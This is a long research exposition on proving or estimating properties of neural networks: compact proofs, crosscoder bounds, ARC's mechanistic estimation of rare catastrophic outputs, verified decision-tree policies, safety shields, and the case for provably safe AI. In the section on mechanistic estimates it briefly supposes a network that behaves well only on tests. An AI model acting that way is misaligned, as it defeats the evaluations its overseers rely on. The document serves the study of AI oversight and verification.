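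$$(AB)_{ri} - (AB)_{rj} \le \sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i',j'}\,(B_{ki'} - B_{kj'})$$

The program can compute this limit without multiplying the matrices. A cruder limit, based only on the singular value decomposition, reduces the guarantee from 63.3% of the 16.8 million inputs to about 57 inputs. The network and the interpretation are the same in both cases, so a poor bound may result from a poor proof technique as much as from a poor understanding of the network.

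### Structureless error

Some of the loss comes from gaps in understanding. The table of attention scores between numbers, a product of four weight matrices, is very simple, with a main pattern ("larger numbers get more attention") about 620 times stronger than the next one. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately could save the program more work, but the proof then has to allow for the parts left out of each matrix combining in the worst way. If each leftover were 10% as large as the main part of its matrix, the worst case for the product would be $1.1^4 - 1$, or 46% of the main part, while the product's actual leftover is under 0.2%.

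When Gross and colleagues tried this, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They call the problem compounding structureless error, where *structureless error* is the part of a network's computation that an interpretation leaves unexplained and a proof must treat as worst-case noise. In practice this noise mostly cancels out, but a proof has to show that it does, and they could only show it by multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

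The researchers also could not simplify the copying path, because they had no explanation for how the head copies 64 different numbers through 32 dimensions. Even their shortest proofs therefore compute the path's full table of inputs and outputs.

Across 102 kinds of proof, shorter ones generally left fewer quantities unexplained. Brute force leaves all $2^{30}$ scores unexplained, one for each answer on each input, while the sub-cubic proofs leave between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$ quantities unexplained. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the interpretation more closely. In the clearest case, the strength of the main attention pattern relative to the next one accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

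### An MLP that adds up rectangles

These transformers had no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that have one and that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but had described its MLP only by running it on every input.

The network represents numbers as angles. Each of the MLP's 512 neurons works mainly with one frequency $k$, a multiple of $2\pi/59$, and its input weights contain an angle $\phi_i$ of its own. Yip and colleagues noticed that the angle in its output weights is almost exactly twice as large. This is what we would expect if the neurons were approximating the area under a curve with rectangles, one per neuron. The area is

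$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $c$ is a possible answer. The result is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

The interpretation turns a question about the MLP into one about how well rectangles approximate a curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance $r$ from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the height of its rectangle is off by at most $2r$. Adding up these errors and the small mismatch between the angles takes one pass through the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

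For the four main frequencies of one network, this proves that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because it adds up the errors as if none of them cancelled. Yip and colleagues know that places with too many rectangles partly make up for places with too few, but they found no efficient way to calculate how much. The bound also covers only the MLP's arithmetic, so it doesn't yet guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

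They trained 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output. Where the rectangles fitted well in those 100 networks, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

The interpretation was still incomplete. It predicts scores proportional to

$$\big|\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b)\big)\big|\,\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

and the first factor nearly vanishes for some pairs of inputs, which should make those answers unreliable. But a formula without that factor fits the network's scores better, explaining 98% of their variation instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one, which supports the right answer exactly where the main frequency fades.

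### Testing rival explanations of one network

The contradictory mechanisms that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite (see the section on matching behaviour) concern networks that combine permutations, or reorderings. Given two reorderings of five objects, the network must name the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, and so 14,400 inputs. One team concluded that the network multiplies matrices representing the reorderings, while another concluded that its neurons respond to *cosets*, which are families of related reorderings, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

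*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more specific structure that accounts for both observations. In a typical case, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each reordering of the objects shuffles the points in the same way. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, and a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs. In an ideal circuit of this kind, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. This makes all 14,400 inputs equivalent, so running the ideal network on one input checks them all.

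The program builds an ideal network from the original network's weights and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in it. It then calculates an upper bound on how far the original's scores can be from the ideal ones. It counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than that bound.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 trained networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and proved an accuracy of 100%. A program based on cosets proved 0% for every network. The program based on sets of points took 0.75 seconds and proved 50.4% on average, with at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for about half.

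The researchers inspected the networks and found that their explanation held in 55 of them, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. In the others, some pairs of points had no neuron, or a quantity that should have been the same for every pair varied. All the networks had the features that the two earlier teams described, so the failed proofs, rather than those features, revealed the difference.

A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, and the coset explanation does describe something real about the neurons. But interventions on the network did not settle whether the explanation was correct either. The coset team had supported its explanation by altering parts of networks and observing the effects. When Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which the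 coset explanation can't be right, the results still appeared to support it.

### Errors that grow with depth

In each of these studies, people had to design a proof for one small task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general method that can, in principle, turn any *crosscoder* into a proof about the model it was trained on. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activity at many layers.

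Write $a_\ell$ for the model's activity after layer $\ell$, $\hat{a}_\ell$ for the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and $f_\ell$ for the layer itself. As in a replacement model, each layer passes on the error it receives and adds a new one, so the total is at most the sum of two parts:

$$\|a_\ell - \hat{a}_\ell\| \le \|f_\ell(a_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(\hat{a}_{\ell-1})\| + \|f_\ell(\hat{a}_{\ell-1}) - \hat{a}_\ell\|$$

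If a layer never magnifies a difference by more than a factor $K$, its *Lipschitz constant*, the first part is at most $K$ times the previous error. If the second part, the new error, is at most $t$, the proven limit $e(\ell)$ obeys

$$e(\ell) = K\,e(\ell-1) + t$$

Starting from no error, the limits are $t$, then $Kt + t$, then $K^2t + Kt + t$, and after $L$ layers

$$e(L) = t\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1}$$

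With $K = 2$, $t = 0.01$ and twelve layers, this is 0.01 × 4,095, or about 41. The real error may be far smaller, but the proof has to cover the case where the error entering each layer lies in the direction that the layer stretches most.

In the last step, the program directly measures the distance between the final reconstruction and the right answers. The model's loss is at most that distance plus $e(L)$.

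### Features that interact

The researchers also divide the new error $t$ into two parts, one of which comes from features acting on the same neuron. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. Together they give ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but separately they give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. A proof that handles each feature separately must count this difference as error, and checking every combination of features would take far too long.

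Their simplest method keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and treats all the others as error. If feature $j$ is one of the others, its contribution to the error at neuron $k$ is proportional to

$$\|w_k\|\,|u_j\,m_{kj}|$$

where $u_j$ is the feature's strength, $m_{kj}$ is its effect on the neuron's input per unit of strength, and $w_k$ is the neuron's output vector.

In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total effect on a typical neuron. Guarantees for the whole model are therefore vacuous (the proven loss is too high to rule anything out), although bounds for a single MLP layer are not.

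Because the interaction error has a formula, the researchers could train crosscoders to reduce it. The largest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance after moderate training of this kind, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A penalty five times as strong halved the performance of the full reconstruction. This training was not enough to give a useful guarantee for the whole model.

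### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case limits may avoid structureless error. In the earlier example of 10,000 unused parts that each shift a score by 0.01, a proof without information about the directions of the shifts must allow for a total shift of 100. If the directions are independent, the total is usually around 1, because random shifts add up in proportion to the square root of their number.

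The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has built a research programme on such estimates. They are called *heuristic* because they rest on assumptions, such as independence, that nobody has proved for the case at hand.

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from ARC, gives the example of a model whose output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Finding one by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate rates. If the conditions always occur together, however, the true chance is one in a million, and the estimate of $10^{-18}$ is too low by a factor of a trillion.

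The main thing a heuristic estimate gives up, compared with a compact proof, is protection against misunderstanding the network. A misunderstanding can only weaken a proof's guarantee, but it can make an estimate too high or too low, and the mistake may not be visible in the result. ARC holds that there is a reason whenever an independence assumption fails, and that an estimator can take the reason into account once someone supplies it.

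ARC wants the estimates to be *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of the term, but roughly it means that the estimates follow from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a structural argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. Ordinary statistics would estimate an average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$ for a network with $n$-bit inputs, because the structural argument gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those hundred. This approach is right for a network that may have learned to behave well only on tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

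### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random testing. The quantity to estimate is a network's average output over random inputs $x$, in a context $c$ that is also random. For every type of network $M$ there should be an estimator $G$, and for every set of weights $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that

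$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error from running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, and the estimator may take about as long as those runs. The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the network's average output, because the explanation is too short to list the average for every context.

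This kind of explanation is very different from the translations in earlier sections. ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm has to use it. The estimator also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the explanation comes from a procedure that follows the network's training and the resulting estimates are accurate on average over training runs.

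### Random networks

ARC's most complete result is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights on normally distributed inputs. They do this from the weights alone, without running the network.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent standard normal inputs. The weighted sum is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The average ReLU output for such a sum is its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is about 1.99 here.

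Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal. The method, *cumulant propagation*, describes each layer's activity by its cumulants, which are the averages, the covariances and, for more accuracy, higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from normal. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before and drops any above a chosen order, which are usually small in wide random networks.

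For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, random testing achieves a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The researchers prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$. The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, and the error is an average over those draws.
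- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU.
- The required accuracy is high, with $\varepsilon^2$ at most proportional to $1/n^2$.

In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat random testing over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the operations. They often took longer to run, because they were not optimised for real hardware. Their advantage also shrinks as networks get deeper.

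The results on rare events matter more for safety. Testing on $N$ random inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in $N$. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, reports that with about as much computation as random testing, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. An earlier project estimated the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. According to *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the models' internals also beat simple random testing in that project.

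ARC has since set up a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs. It has also extended its methods to other estimation problems that involve products of random quantities.

### The gap to trained networks

The hardest part of the problem is explaining learned structure, which random networks don't have. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops these. ARC plans to record structure as training creates it and pass this to the estimator as advice. Its main attempt so far is on networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. By the end of 2025, this work had made progress but was not complete.

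In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC describes many of the ideas about structure as "half-baked". ARC does not yet have one non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and Winer writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Real data is another obstacle, because the theorem assumes inputs with a known distribution, whereas developers have only samples of what people type into a chatbot. Winer thinks that as long as the analysis of the model stays mechanistic, it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples, because nobody has optimised those inputs to fool us.

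In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

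## What a proof about the translation says about the original

Someone who has proved a property of a translation can try to show that the original has it too, which requires further evidence that the two agree. They can also run the translation instead of the original, so that the proof applies directly to the system in use. Or they can use the translation only to look for faults and check each one on the original.

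### Carrying the proof back

Suppose the original is a filter that decides whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Its translation scores "refuse" at 2.0 and "answer" at 1.5, and someone has proved that no score differs from the original's by more than 0.2. The original then scores "refuse" at 1.8 or more and "answer" at 1.7 or less, so it also decides that the chatbot should refuse.

In general, let the translation $g$ prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ by a lead of $m$, and let every score be within $\delta$ of the original's score $f$. Then

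$$f_a - f_b \;\ge\; (g_a - \delta) - (g_b + \delta) \;=\; m - 2\delta$$

The decision carries over if the lead $m$ is greater than $2\delta$. Here $2\delta$ is 0.4, so a lead of 0.5 is enough but a lead of 0.3 is not. To carry a property back over a whole declared domain, both the limit $\delta$ and a large enough lead must hold on every input in it. Properties of a single score are simpler. To show that the original never scores an action above 1.0, we can prove that the translation never scores it above 0.8.

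Match accuracy can't replace $\delta$. Suppose a translation provably refuses every dangerous request and matches the original on 99% of all requests. Together, these facts imply only that the dangerous requests the original answers make up at most 1% of all requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the original could answer every dangerous request and still meet that bound.

A single mismatch can matter even more when a system makes a series of decisions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the example of an agent in a corridor. The expert walks left and turns off at one spot, for a reward of, say, 30. A policy that always goes left matches the expert everywhere except at that spot but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees with the expert at almost every step but collects 29.5 at the other end.

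Errors also compound. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a policy can be robust at every single step and still become unsafe over a long run. We can put a limit on this effect, because two policies that start in the same state follow the same path until they first disagree. If they disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions, the chance of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. The original's probability of an accident, $p_f$, and the translation's, $p_g$, therefore satisfy

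$$p_f \le p_g + H\varepsilon$$

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) applied this formula to simulated drones that search a grid for targets, in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They turned each drone's neural network into a decision tree with about 1,800 branching points, which matched the network on 97.9% of decisions. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of events in a formal model, calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision among five drones, below their limit of 1%. But the mismatch rate is 2.1% and a run lasts up to 200 steps, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so this bound is as vacuous as the whole-model guarantees from crosscoders. Proving that the networks stay below 1% with this formula would require a mismatch rate of 0.0035%, 600 times lower.

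Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. The other safety figures they compared were also within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' figures. One reason may be that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was close enough for a collision to be likely. The figures for finding all three targets differed more, at 43.8% from the model checker and 48.2% from the simulation. The simulations are good evidence about the networks, but that evidence does not depend on the trees. The figures for the trees are also estimates, because the formal model approximates how neighbouring drones behave.

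### Running the translation instead

If the translation itself meets the specification, people can deploy it without proving that it matches the original, but they lose whatever abilities the translation has lost. Somani's verified distillation involved this tradeoff, but researchers have studied it most in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's *policy* is the function that picks an action in each state.

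A decision tree is a convenient form for a policy that someone wants to verify. Each branching point compares one number, such as a ball's position, with a threshold, and each end point specifies an action. The tree therefore divides the space of states into boxes, with one action per box.

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, *distils* a network into a tree, meaning that it trains the tree to imitate the network:

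1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reached.
4. Add these examples to the rest, fit a new tree, and repeat.

The third step matters because an imperfect tree wanders into states that the network would have avoided. VIPER also picks examples more often if a mistake there would be costly, which deals with the problem in the corridor. The weight of a state $s$ is

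$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network expects from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it expects if it takes action $a$ first. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes played the Atari game Pong perfectly. Without it, a perfect tree needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property proved for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Same action after small changes to five sampled states |
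| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The proof for simplified Pong uses induction to cover games of any length. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it can fall and return within 40 steps. A solver checked that the ball comes back up within that time from every allowed state with the ball in the upper half.

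The first tree failed this check, although it had played 50 perfect games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The original network didn't have this fault, so distillation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues fixed it by adding a rule at the top of the tree and, separately, by making the paddle longer. The solver then proved each version correct in under five seconds. However, the longer paddle changes the game. Neither proof applies to the network, which could have undiscovered faults of its own.

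### How far the proved properties reach

The cart-pole proof covers ten steps of a 200-step task and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) made 21 new VIPER trees for a standard version of the task and tried to verify them for all 200 steps. None passed, and the researchers found actual failures in 20 of them. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

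Some proved properties are only loosely related to safety. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a short program that drives a simulated racing car, and proves that it accelerates smoothly. If the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.003 in total over six steps, the accelerator setting changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. This holds for every possible sequence of readings, but it doesn't rule out crashing.

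### What the translation costs

The loss of ability varies greatly between tasks. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared networks with trees distilled from them and with trees that they trained directly on the task. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Network | Distilled tree | Tree trained directly |
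|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −150 | −57 |

The directly trained trees were also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292. Neither kind of tree could land the spacecraft, a task that counts as solved at 200 points. On one maze with lava, however, the directly trained tree scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

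Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They distilled expert networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and much smaller networks. These almost always matched the experts on simple control tasks but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. None mastered Seaquest, an Atari game whose state consists of 180 numbers.

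Simple policies sometimes work better in unfamiliar conditions. A video accompanying *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares a neural network and a program on a racetrack that neither was trained on. The network crashed before finishing a lap, but the program didn't.

### Training until the proof goes through

König and colleagues use a failed proof to improve the policy during training, rather than verifying a finished policy and discarding it if it fails. They train trees directly, so there is no original network to match. Their verifier begins with a box containing every possible starting state. The tree's thresholds cut the box into pieces with one action each, and the verifier calculates where each piece could move next. It repeats this until some piece might leave the safe region, then traces that piece back several steps. Half of the next round of training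 starts from the states it finds there.

The verifier makes each piece slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm. It also rounds every limit outwards, which accounts for the floating-point errors that complicated Somani's proof.

On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and none reached 200 steps. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On the task of driving a car out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every allowed start, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. Much of this success came from alternating training and verification, since 46 of 60 runs succeeded without the special starting states. All of these proofs depend on an accurate model of the environment,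 which is easy to get for a simulated car.

### Keeping the network behind a verified guard

The original network can also keep running. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a verified program as a *shield* for the network. The program comes with an *invariant*, a condition on the state that implies safety and that the program's own actions never break. At each step, the shield checks the network's chosen action and substitutes the program's action only if the network's would break the invariant.

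The guarantee covers the network and shield together, and it holds even if the program imitates the network poorly. A poor program reduces performance only when it takes over from the network. But the shield has to be correct and stay in place, and it can only prevent harms that someone has expressed as a condition on the state.

### Using a translation to find faults

A translation can help find faults even if nobody has proved anything about it. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid with lava and a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task every time, but none of its rules involved the goal. It had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did neural policies for the same task. They then retrained the tree with random layouts, and it learned to look for the goal.

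The paddle fault in simplified Pong shows why people must check faults found in the translation against the original. This usually takes little work, because they only have to run the original on the suspicious input. If the original fails too, the fault is real, however poor the translation. If a search of the translation finds nothing, the original may still have faults that the translation does not reproduce.

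### Should powerful AI be verified code?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to run the translation instead of the network for the most powerful AI systems. Neural networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, but people would deploy ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only code with such a proof. A language model could write the code, or an AI system could extract it from a trained network. Tegmark helped develop MIPS, which attempted this kind of extraction and which Michaud and colleagues call a small step. David Dalrymple and others have also argued for verified AI systems.

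Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They argue that neural networks are better than other software at learning, because gradients guide each improvement, but have no special advantage in running what they have learned. The spacecraft results don't refute this, since a small decision tree is far more limited than a general program. But the argument holds only if someone can find the program. MIPS failed on about half of its small tasks, and nobody has extracted a whole language model as code.

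They also argue that proof is the only reliable protection against a superintelligent adversary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a capable enough attacker may find out how. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof short enough to find, and for a trained network the shortest one might amount to running the network on every input.

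The theorem also applies to a formal description of the system, and that description may be wrong about the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Tegmark and Omohundro propose working out how far real hardware can depart from its formal model and including that error in the proof. They list this as an open research problem.

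### Specifying harm

A proof also needs a precise statement of what the system must not do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that rules such as "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. The difficulty arises even in small simulations. Kohler and colleagues tested their policies by asking a solver random questions, and they say that how to choose questions that cover every risk is an open problem.

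Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable requirements are easy to state, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They would start with these and keep people in charge of specifications, with help from AI. This is a good answer for computer security, but it is less convincing for some of their other goals, such as an AI that never lies, because a formal definition of lying would have to cover what the system believes and what its words mean.

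They also suggest checking actions instead of the system that proposes them. For instance, a DNA synthesis machine could require a proof that an order is safe before synthesizing it. An opaque network could then stay in use, as it can behind a shield, but someone would still have to define what makes an order safe.

By 2026 the disagreement over specifications had narrowed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that existing tools can give strong guarantees once they have a correct formal policy. It says the unsolved part is turning people's ordinary-language descriptions of what they want into such a policy and checking the result.

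### Global proofs or bounded ones

The number of possible inputs is another objection, but it doesn't by itself rule out a proof. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens, yet four cases were enough to prove the parity automaton correct on infinitely many strings. The problem is that nobody has found a comparably simple structure in a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that language models look too messy to verify, which is why they want to replace them.

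Critics who still see a use for formal methods would rather use them to make networks easier to debug. They would find the mechanism behind a particular fault, change it, and prove that the change removes the fault on a stated set of inputs without altering other behaviour on those inputs. This doesn't require a general definition of harm or a single correct explanation of the network. Somani's three-connection circuit is an early example of a mechanism with a proof on a bounded domain.

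This approach is weak against attackers, who can choose inputs outside the stated set. The proof also has to cover the full network, because a verified mechanism may have a backup, as it did in Somani's model. Still, for a developer who needs to repair a deployed language model, current methods are much closer to providing a bounded guarantee than a proof of overall safety.

### Now that AI can write the proofs

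In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the two hardest steps in their plan were writing verifiable code and proving it correct. They expected AI to take over the proving, citing a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one formal library. AI systems have since gone much further. Examples include the proof for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm and the proofs GPT-6 Astra wrote for Papazov and colleagues.

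This makes the case for verified code considerably stronger than it was in 2023, because writing proofs is now less of an obstacle. In November 2026, König and colleagues wrote that they expect safety-critical applications to require a proof before deployment, and that they consider such proofs feasible for decision trees. But better provers help advocates of bounded guarantees just as much, and someone still has to decide what to specify. Provers also can't prove a false statement, so none could have certified the cart-pole tree that fails from 12 starting states in 100 million. Papazov and colleagues still needed an unproved assumption to apply their theorems about the extracted controllers to the original networks.
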